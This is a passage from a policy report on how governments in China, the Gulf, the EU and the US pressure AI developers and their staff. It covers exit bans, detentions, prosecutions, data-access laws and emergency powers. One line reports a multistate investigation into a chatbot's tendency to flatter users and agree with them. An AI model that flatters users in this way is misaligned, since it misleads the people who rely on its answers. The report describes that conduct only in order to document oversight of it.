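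No known model from G42 or the institute has come close enough to the frontier to test the promise. The institute's Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so Falcon 180B took 6 × 1.8 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is 38% of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The institute's later Falcon models are smaller. Either developer could train a much larger model if it used its chips for training instead of renting them out.

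Enforcement of G42's framework depends on the company's own leadership. The four executives who oversee it answer to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman and, according to Fortune, its controlling shareholder. If, as national security adviser, he wanted a model released, they could cite the framework to object but would have no outside body to appeal to. No UAE law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a regulator there could not enforce it either. If Sheikh Tahnoon takes the risks seriously, he could enforce the framework faster than any Western agency, with one instruction to the board, and G42's critics have no evidence that he doesn't take them seriously.

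Microsoft is the strongest outside check on G42 because it has a board seat and audit rights and can take disputes to arbitration. Washington's conditions have mostly concerned Chinese access and chip security, and no public condition requires G42 to test models for dangerous capabilities. If G42 became an American company, American courts and regulators could reach it more easily. California's SB 53 would still not apply until G42 trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 26 times the number used for Falcon 180B. American ownership would also expose G42 to the kind of pressure that the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

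The Technology Innovation Institute has no foreign shareholder and no known equivalent of the Microsoft agreement. It publishes the weights of its Falcon models, so a regulator could not recall them. It belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council, and BIS has not said publicly whether that makes it a government agency under the July exemption. If it is one, it can buy advanced American chips without a licence or any condition on what it trains with them.

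## Detention, exit bans and prosecution of individuals

Besides threatening a company's income, products or supplies, a government can detain or prosecute the people who run it, or stop them from leaving the country. A company that loses a contract can spread the loss over its shareholders, keeps its other customers and may win damages later, whereas a founder under an exit ban personally loses the freedom to travel and cannot recover that time even by winning an appeal. The threat alone may be enough to make executives comply, because those who have seen a colleague held at the border know what a summons could lead to.

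A personal threat also separates a founder's interests from the company's. As an invented example, suppose a safety commitment is worth $100 million to a company and its founder owns 10% of the shares, making the founder's share of that value $10 million. If the founder would pay $60 million to avoid a year's exit ban and sees a 20% chance of one, the expected personal loss is $12 million. A founder who considers only these sums would give up the commitment, although the company would lose $100 million. A stubborn founder might keep the commitment regardless of the personal loss.

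### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent runs largely on other companies' models, so Manus is not a frontier developer, but its case is the clearest example of how Beijing uses restrictions on individuals in the AI industry. The company started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would close its Chinese operations. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale broke Chinese law.

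In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel inside China. Both accounts rely on the *Financial Times*, which cited unnamed people.

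No Chinese agency announced the ban. On 26 March a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter and suggested asking the relevant authorities, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The foreign ministry does not normally decide exit bans, so his statement may have been literally true.

On 27 April the NDRC published a one-line decision that prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and required the parties to withdraw. The decision gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but began to undo it. From the beginning of June it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August Manus said it would soon be independent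 again.

The founders' position improved only after that. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), again citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 17 August that Beijing planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the separation. They had also told Manus that its business would not suffer once the separation was complete, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

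Manus's founders took charge again on 1 September, after earlier shareholders including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reports that the company had raised $500 million by mid-October. The Chinese government has not publicly confirmed that the exit bans existed or that they have ended.

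It is hard to say how much the bans contributed. Meta had its own reason to avoid a fight with Beijing, since Chinese advertisers brought it about $18 billion in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue. But Meta said most of Manus's employees were in Singapore, where Chinese officials could not search an office or seize a server, whereas the state could hold the founders once they came to Beijing. Singapore did not object. According to Caixin, Singapore said the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

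Beijing's aim was understandable, since Washington would probably also block a Chinese company from buying a promising American AI developer. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that China's ban on the purchase mirrored American export controls and investment curbs. But an American review would normally restrict the deal and leave the founders free to travel while they contested it.

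### The law behind an exit ban

Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law already let central government departments bar a citizen's exit on national security grounds. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, identify this as the existing basis for exit restrictions. Nobody has said publicly whether officials relied on it against the Manus founders.

Since 15 September 2026, the State Council's Order 841 has provided a more specific basis for exit bans. Under the text given in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may bar citizens from leaving China if they have violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Other bans under the same article last from six months to three years, but the order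 sets no length for this one, so it could continue indefinitely.

Song and Guan stress that officials must find a violation and that a person's job or employer is not enough. Officials must also give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and remedies, unless the notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily cover most AI cases, since a ban of this kind already rests on a finding about technological security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said only actual cases would show outsiders how far the power extends.

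A person under an exit ban can request administrative reconsideration, normally within 60 days. If a central ministry made the decision, it reviews that decision itself. The person can then sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Neither route automatically suspends the ban, and a person who never received written reasons has little to argue against. The government describes the order as protecting travellers' lawful rights as well as national security, and a written notice would be an improvement on what Xiao and Ji reportedly received.

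### Permission to travel

Most Chinese AI staff under restrictions are not accused of anything. On 26 May, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before going abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to report their trips but did not always need permission. In 2025, the authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

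Some employers hold their staff's passports themselves. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces the practice to DeepSeek after the success of its R1 model, and calls it an exit ban in practice, applied without judicial review. Staff are told that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. Chinese law requires people with access to state secrets to get approval for foreign travel, so officials may have extended that category to staff at private laboratories, though no published rule does so.

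In September the government widened the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An executive who might have risked a personal ban now has to consider a child's place at a foreign university. It is unknown how many people the rule affects or how often officials refuse permission. If they approve nearly every trip, the rule mainly serves to inform the state about who is meeting whom.

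The restrictions may drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* (heise) suggests that specialists who want international careers may leave earlier, before they become important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

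China's technology industry had seen harsher treatment before. Bao Fan disappeared in February 2023. He ran the investment bank China Renaissance and had helped arrange the mergers that created Didi and Meituan. The bank's shares at one point fell by half. It later announced that he was cooperating with an investigation, and he resigned a year after he disappeared. Chinese media reported his release in August 2025. Xiao Jianhua, a financier with Canadian citizenship, disappeared from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017. A Shanghai court tried him in 2022, without admitting Canadian diplomats, and sentenced him to 13 years for financial crimes. Neither case concerned AI, but a founder summoned by Beijing will probably know of both.

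### The Riyadh detentions

The best-known example in the Gulf began on 4 November 2017, when King Salman of Saudi Arabia created an anti-corruption committee under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, with power to arrest people, ban travel and freeze assets. That night it began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. By the end of January 2018 the attorney general had summoned 381 people, some only as witnesses. He valued the settlements with detainees at more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion) in property, companies, cash and other assets. Most detainees who settled never went before a judge, and the government did not publish the terms. The *New York Times* reported that detainees were physically abused, which the government denied.

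One of the detainees was Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whose company Kingdom Holding owned shares in Twitter and Apple. He was released after almost three months and said he had reached a confidential understanding with the government. In 2022 the Saudi sovereign fund bought about 17% of Kingdom Holding for $1.5 billion, though no public evidence links the purchase to his detention. Kingdom Holding later invested in xAI. Detainees who wanted to go home had to accept whatever terms the government offered, even if its supporters were right that the ruler was finally dealing with corruption the courts had ignored.

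Later Saudi cases involving technology have mostly concerned speech. Saudi Arabia imprisoned two volunteer Wikipedia administrators in 2020. One of them, Osama Khalid, received five years. An appeal court raised his sentence to 32 years in 2022, though rights groups say judges have since shortened it. No Gulf government has publicly detained the head of an AI developer. Gulf governments have less need to, because the leaders of G42 and Humain already owe their positions to the ruling families.

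### France's cases against Durov and X

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision to hold a trial. The suspected offences included refusing to give investigators information they had lawfully requested, and complicity in crimes users committed through Telegram, such as distributing child abuse images. The judges released him on bail of €5 million, ordered him to report to the police twice a week and barred him from leaving France.

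Durov had been unable to leave France for more than six months when a judge let him travel to Dubai in March 2025. The court lifted the remaining travel limits that November. Xiao and Ji had reportedly been unable to leave China for slightly less time when the *Financial Times* wrote about them in August. The cases differ in procedure. Durov knew which judges had restricted him and what he was suspected of, had lawyers, and could ask for changes or appeal. President Emmanuel Macron said the arrest was "in no way a political decision".

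In September 2024, after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. By its own figures, as reported by 404 Media, it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 over the whole year. In December it joined a British scheme against child abuse images that it had long refused to join. The arrest was probably the main cause of these changes, given the timing, though other pressures may have contributed.

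Durov argues that chief executives should not be charged with crimes that users commit on their platforms. In May 2025 he also claimed that the head of France's foreign intelligence service had asked him to silence conservative Romanian channels before an election, which the service denied. Durov had an interest in discrediting the French state, but if his account is true, the intelligence chief used his access to a man under judicial restrictions to ask for something outside the case.

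The criminal inquiry into X concerns AI more directly. Paris prosecutors opened it in July 2025 over suspected manipulation of the network's algorithm. They later extended it to Grok, first over Holocaust denial and then, in January 2026, over the sexualised images that also led to the European Commission's case. In February they searched X's Paris offices and invited Elon Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. Musk did not attend, according to press reports. X denies wrongdoing and calls the case political.

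At this early stage, French prosecutors lead the inquiry, but they generally need a judge's permission to search premises without consent. Only a judge can issue an arrest warrant for a suspect who stays away. Musk lives in Texas, and the United States is unlikely to extradite him over what Grok published, so his main personal risk is losing the ability to travel to France and possibly to other EU countries. In its case, the Commission can penalise only the company. X had restricted Grok's image tool before the search, so the search did not cause that change.

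### American prosecutions and visas

Anyone who wilfully breaks American export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That helps to explain why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 so quickly in June. Executives who knowingly ignored the Commerce Department's letter would have risked prosecution themselves, and the company's doubts about the letter's legal basis would have been an uncomfortable defence to rely on at trial.

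So far prosecutors have used these and related laws against theft and smuggling. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In March prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The charge has not been proven in court. Defendants in these cases are publicly indicted and have a right to a jury trial, and the government must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

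Politics can still affect a prosecution. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in December 2018 on fraud charges linked to sanctions on Iran. Days later President Trump said he might intervene if it helped a trade deal with China. China detained two Canadians the same month. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before a deal with US prosecutors freed her, and China released the Canadians the same day. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Beijing discourages AI executives from visiting the United States partly because it fears that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips.

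American developers employ many foreign researchers, and immigration decisions require much less proof than prosecutions. Courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. A worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, initially for a year, and let the homeland security secretary exempt an individual, a company or an entire industry. The secretary can therefore reward one developer with an exemption and refuse another without accusing either of wrongdoing. There is no public evidence that officials have used this discretion to change a developer's safety policy.

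These barriers also give China a chance to recruit foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the US administration has made foreign hiring harder while Beijing offers scientists a new visa and generous grants, but that China still struggles to attract them.

### What personal pressure does to safety work

An engineer who needs official permission to visit a conference has a reason not to criticise an employer or the government beforehand. In the United States, California's SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, but a dismissed employee on a visa must still find another sponsor while any lawsuit proceeds. Evidence that either group reports fewer problems is lacking, and unreported problems are hard to detect. The incentive to stay silent is strongest for senior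 researchers, who know most about a model's failures.

Researchers also lose contact with colleagues abroad. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, who expects top researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the practical knowledge people learn by working together. In safety research, this includes how to bring out a model's hidden abilities, which few papers explain fully.

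Fewer Chinese scientists may be able to attend meetings with Western scientists abroad, though meetings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety can continue in Chinese cities. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists five sessions. Reduced attendance abroad could matter more to companies that do little safety research themselves. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as something the rules require, not as a research priority of their own.

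Travel controls can also help developers keep their safety commitments to protect models from theft. Researchers abroad may face recruiters, thieves or questioning by foreign police. A government can reduce that risk by limiting travel for the few people who know a laboratory's security arrangements. This argument does not justify restricting researchers without that knowledge, or executives' children.

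No government has publicly detained or charged anyone for releasing a dangerous AI model or violating a developer's safety framework. Prosecutors would struggle to find an offence to charge, because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 penalise companies rather than individuals, and China's Order 841 covers technology leaving the country, regardless of its safety. The Telegram case, which concerned a messaging service, is the nearest example of personal pressure improving compliance with rules meant to protect the public.

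A closer precedent comes from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, which broke Chinese guidelines and was condemned worldwide. No law specifically made his experiment a crime, so a Shenzhen court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then added an offence to its criminal code, in force since March 2021, that covers implanting gene-edited embryos. Legislators could define a similar offence for AI, such as knowingly releasing a model that has failed a required test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. They would first need a compulsory test with a clear threshold for failure, which none of the four systems has.

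## Laws that compel companies to hand over data and model access

Regulators and prosecutors can do little about an AI company unless they know what its models and their users have done. They get some of that information through data mandates. These laws can require a company to store data inside the country, where police can reach the servers, or to hand over particular users' data, such as a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. They can also require the company to provide a copy of the model's weights or a kind of access to the model that ordinary customers lack. Disclosing a conversation exposes one user, but a state that has the weights can run the model for any purpose, without the developer's filters or knowledge.

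### A warrant for one conversation

In 2025, Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse images. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and described some of the prompts and replies. The agency then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over the data of the user who had entered those prompts. According to Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre on internet law, this was the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data, though courts may have sealed others.

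To get such a warrant, an agent must show a judge probable cause to believe that the conversations contain evidence of a crime. The rule comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects messages that service providers hold. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies count as the contents of communications, so a subpoena, which needs no judge, is not enough. The agent's affidavit cited the 1986 law, which suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may simply have reused a template.

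OpenAI (2025) applies the same rule to government requests. It gives American authorities the content of conversations only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", but gives them names and payment details in response to a subpoena. The request must identify the account and the period. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or circumstances are exceptional. It may also disclose data without a court order to prevent death or serious injury. xAI's policy is looser because it lists a subpoena as an acceptable form of legal process.

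OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, or roughly one in 9.5 million of its approximately 800 million weekly users. Anthropic received only two content requests in the same period and answered both, but provided data for seven of 20 requests for account details. These counts exclude private lawsuits, which can compel much larger disclosures. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with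 identifying details removed.

The warrant in the child abuse case also showed that OpenAI can find an account from a fragment of a conversation. Police could therefore ask for everyone who typed a certain question, including people they have no reason to suspect. Pfefferkorn compares this with geofence warrants, which police use to identify every phone near a crime scene and which came to make up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain such location records from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn expected that it would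 not settle the matter for chatbots, whatever the outcome.

### American orders that reach abroad

An American warrant also covers data on foreign servers. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and while the Supreme Court was considering the case in 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. A provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The act did not change the standard for a warrant. It also lets the US government make agreements under which foreign police can send their own orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while the EU and the Gulf states do not.

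Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a warrant for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence propose rules for choosing targets and handling the results, and a special surveillance court reviews them once a year. Officials then pick the targets themselves. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing by two civil liberties groups in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, puts the number of targets at nearly 300,000 people and organisations. Agencies also collect the targets' correspondence with Americans. A 2024 law widened the set of companies that must help, which Goitein (2026) called "a dizzying range" in congressional testimony.

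A chatbot company that thinks an order is unlawful can challenge it in the surveillance court, which has 30 days to rule. Michigan Public (2026) reports that refusing to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but it would also be in contempt of court.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but orders the court had already approved remain in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). They can remain in force until 17 March 2027 at the latest, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Supporters hope to revive the section through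 the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want any renewal to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans.

How often agencies use these powers on AI companies is mostly secret, and companies are allowed to publish only ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 national security demands in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, and Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for all of 2024.

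These powers are poorly suited to obtaining model weights. The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act cover customers' messages and records, and section 702 covers communications, but the weights are the developer's own property. The government could obtain them with an ordinary search warrant if they were evidence of a crime, for example after a theft. If a developer stores its weights with a cloud provider such as Amazon, it is that provider's customer, so a warrant served on Amazon might also cover them. The government would still need probable cause, and no such case is publicly known.

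### China's duty to assist

Chinese investigators do not need a judge's approval to obtain a user's conversation with a chatbot. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, police and state security agencies may collect data after "strict approval procedures" within the government, and companies "shall cooperate". The fine for refusing is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), less than a third of one day's fine under section 702. Companies face more pressure than the fine suggests, because the state also licenses their chatbots and can stop their executives from travelling. Chinese platforms must also verify their users' identities and keep network logs for at least six months, so police seldom have to identify a user from a fragment of text. As far as public records show, no leading Chinese developer publishes a count of government requests for data.

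Foreign governments worry more about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its main duty is that organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help, and other articles let them examine files and commandeer communications equipment and buildings.

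Read broadly, China's intelligence law requires a company to do whatever an intelligence officer asks. Tanner notes that the law never defines "intelligence", gives no right to refuse, and threatens detention for "obstruction" without distinguishing it from failure to help. It also provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand. The US counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned American firms that China's security laws expand the state's legal grounds for accessing their data in China. In the Swedish policy brief *Kinas underrättelselag*, Carlsson (2025) adds that several of these laws also apply outside China.

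The narrow reading of Article 7 relies on the words "according to law". On this reading, the article states a general civic duty, and an agency that wants data must still find a specific power elsewhere, such as Article 35, and follow its procedure. The law also requires agencies to respect citizens' lawful rights, and its drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, though companies still count as organisations. Huawei obtained a legal opinion supporting the narrow reading, and the foreign ministry has said that Beijing does not ask companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad. Huawei and TikTok say they have never received such a demand. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, replies that outsiders cannot check this and that either company would break Chinese law by refusing.

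The narrow reading fits the text reasonably well, but it would give a company little protection. Its lawyers could cite the words "according to law", but no independent court would stop the officers while it considered the argument. Sacks (2020), in *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement*, urged American policymakers to find out how Chinese access to data works in practice before acting, and there is still little public evidence about this.

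China keeps data within its authorities' reach by requiring operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that hold personal data on very large numbers of people, to store it in mainland China. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends the personal data of more than a million people abroad in a year. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese government's permission. DeepSeek would therefore break Chinese law if it handed over such data under an American warrant without that permission.

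In 2020 Beijing also added personalised recommendation and some voice and language technologies to its list of exports that need a licence, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Chinese developers have kept publishing model weights that anyone can download, so those weights have not faced a similar barrier.

### Privacy law as a brake in Europe

An investigator who wants a French user's ChatGPT data has to go to an Irish company, because OpenAI serves Europeans through a subsidiary in Dublin. Under its policy, OpenAI requires an order authorised by an Irish judge and directs most requests from other countries through official channels between governments, which can take months. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let a judge in one member state directly order a provider in another to hand over content, normally within ten days, or eight hours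 in an emergency. The regulation covers communication services and services built around storing users' data, but it is unclear whether a chatbot qualifies.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can also block foreign demands. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. OpenAI could thus receive an American warrant for a European user's conversations that its Irish subsidiary may not lawfully hand over. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would be protected from an American order, but that no such case had arisen.

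European regulators take the broad reading of Chinese law seriously. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had let staff in China view Europeans' data without showing that the data was as safe there as in the EU. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified the National Intelligence Law as one of several Chinese laws that differ materially from European standards.

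Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has taken stronger action against chatbots than any other privacy regulator. On 31 March 2023 it announced an immediate limit on OpenAI's use of Italians' data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding clearer notices, a form for objecting to training and an age confirmation. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same issues. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026, according to press reports.

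In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored it. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its privacy policy said that it stored data in China. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but according to press reports, the website and installed copies still worked at first. DeepSeek later did deal with Italy's competition authority, and promised clearer warnings about false answers.

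The speed of the Garante's first order mattered more than the fine. OpenAI changed its product within four weeks to regain access to the Italian market, while a court overturned the fine more than a year after the Garante imposed it. The regulator had much less leverage over a Chinese company that had no European office and only downloads to lose there. Both orders were meant to protect users' privacy and did not address how dangerous the models were.

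### The Gulf and its data embassies

In the Gulf, how investigators can obtain a chatbot's user data depends on who runs the chatbot. Humain's Arabic chatbot belongs to the Saudi state, and Saudi Arabia's privacy law, enforced since September 2024, allows disclosure to public bodies for security purposes without the user's consent. An American company can insist on American legal process, since no Gulf state has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. OpenAI's policy lets it answer some foreign orders directly, but only when that is consistent with US law and international human rights norms.

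A state that cannot compel a company may recruit an insider. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Abouammo had looked up the account details of the kingdom's critics in exchange for money and a luxury watch. AI developers that open offices in the region take on the same risk, and the records they hold are far more intimate than Twitter's.

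Data storage rules in the Gulf vary by country and type of data. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both keep much of their sensitive state data within their borders, and the UAE generally keeps health data in the country too. Saudi Arabia's first privacy law, from 2021, nearly banned transfers abroad, but amendments in 2023 relaxed it, partly to attract foreign business.

Gulf governments also want to store other countries' data, but foreign customers fear that local police could access it. Their answer is the data embassy, a data centre or part of one where the stored data stays under a foreign country's law. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg after a 2017 treaty that made the premises inviolable, like an ordinary embassy. Bahrain extended the idea to business in 2018 with a law that applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to the data it stores in Bahraini data centres. In April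 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would create three kinds of data embassy, one for foreign governments' own data centres, one for operators under an agreement between two states, and one for ordinary cloud customers who choose a foreign law.

Under the last version, a Saudi investigator who wanted a foreign customer's chat logs would have to go through the courts of that customer's country, and Saudi courts would help carry out those courts' orders. The host still controls the site, though, so this legal protection depends on the host wanting to keep its reputation with other customers. No public document grants data embassy status to OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi.

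### Demands for the model itself

The four systems give investigators fairly similar access to one suspect's conversations. They differ much more in who approves the request and in the access they give to the model.

| | Storage in the country | A user's conversations | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty, but limits on bulk transfers to China and five other countries | A judge's warrant, or yearly court approval of rules for targeting foreigners abroad | No surveillance law aimed at weights; access through contracts and voluntary review |
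| China | Duty for critical infrastructure and very large holders of personal data | Approval within the government | No published duty to hand over weights, but a broad duty to assist intelligence work |
| European Union | No general duty, but limits on transfers | An order under national law, or under the new EU rules | The Commission can demand weights for an evaluation |
| Gulf | Duties for some health and state data | Few published limits on security agencies | State ownership of the main local developers |

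The EU has the strongest privacy law of the four and also the most explicit power to demand model weights, but it can use that power only to evaluate whether a developer is meeting its safety duties. China has published nothing so specific, although its powers to examine files and commandeer facilities could cover a server that holds a closed model. The Chinese state needs no legal power to obtain the many Chinese models that anyone can download. A Gulf ruler can instruct the board of a state developer to provide access.

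The US armed forces already have copies of some models, including Anthropic's, under contract. To obtain a model without the developer's consent, a US agency has to turn to laws other than the surveillance laws, such as the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

### Access that protects and access that overrides

Compelled disclosure can show whether a company is keeping its safety promises. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of American states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over possible harm to users. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) describes the investigation as the first major one into how a chatbot behaves, especially its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A subpoena can obtain internal test results and emails that a published safety framework would not include.

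User data can also reveal a threat early enough to act on it. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier and had considered telling the police, but decided the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. That month it also reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could describe the operation only because it had looked at the user's requests.

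A government with access to a model can undermine its developer's commitments by using the model for surveillance the developer has forbidden. The state may not need any of the developer's own data to do this. The ACLU and CDT filing lists five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, that bought access to records of Americans' internet traffic, which can reveal the websites a person visits. The 1986 law does not stop such purchases because it does not cover data brokers. Agencies lacked a way to read so much material, but a language model can connect an anonymous phone's movements with a name, a workplace and a place of worship.

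The filing therefore argues that a contract limited to "lawful" uses would do very little to protect Americans. It cites the bulk collection of telephone records after 2001, when a statute let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation and officials secretly took this to cover records of almost every call in the country. The groups are advocates who oppose such programmes, but the telephone collection is well documented. They also concede that Anthropic's position has a weakness, because the company reportedly did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which may include Americans' messages.

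A developer can protect its users from demands for the data it holds by storing less. Google eventually changed how it kept location records so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. An AI company that did the same with conversations would have less to give the police, but it would also find it harder to notice a user planning an attack or an agent breaking into someone else's computers.

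## What happens to safety commitments in a crisis

A government that wants something from an AI company normally has to follow a procedure, which gives the company time to argue, sue or find other customers. In a war or another crisis, emergency powers let the government go further than usual or act faster, which leaves the company less time to respond. All four systems have such powers, though legislators wrote most of them with steel, fuel or epidemics in mind.

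### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), they presented it as a way to use the company's software without its agreement.

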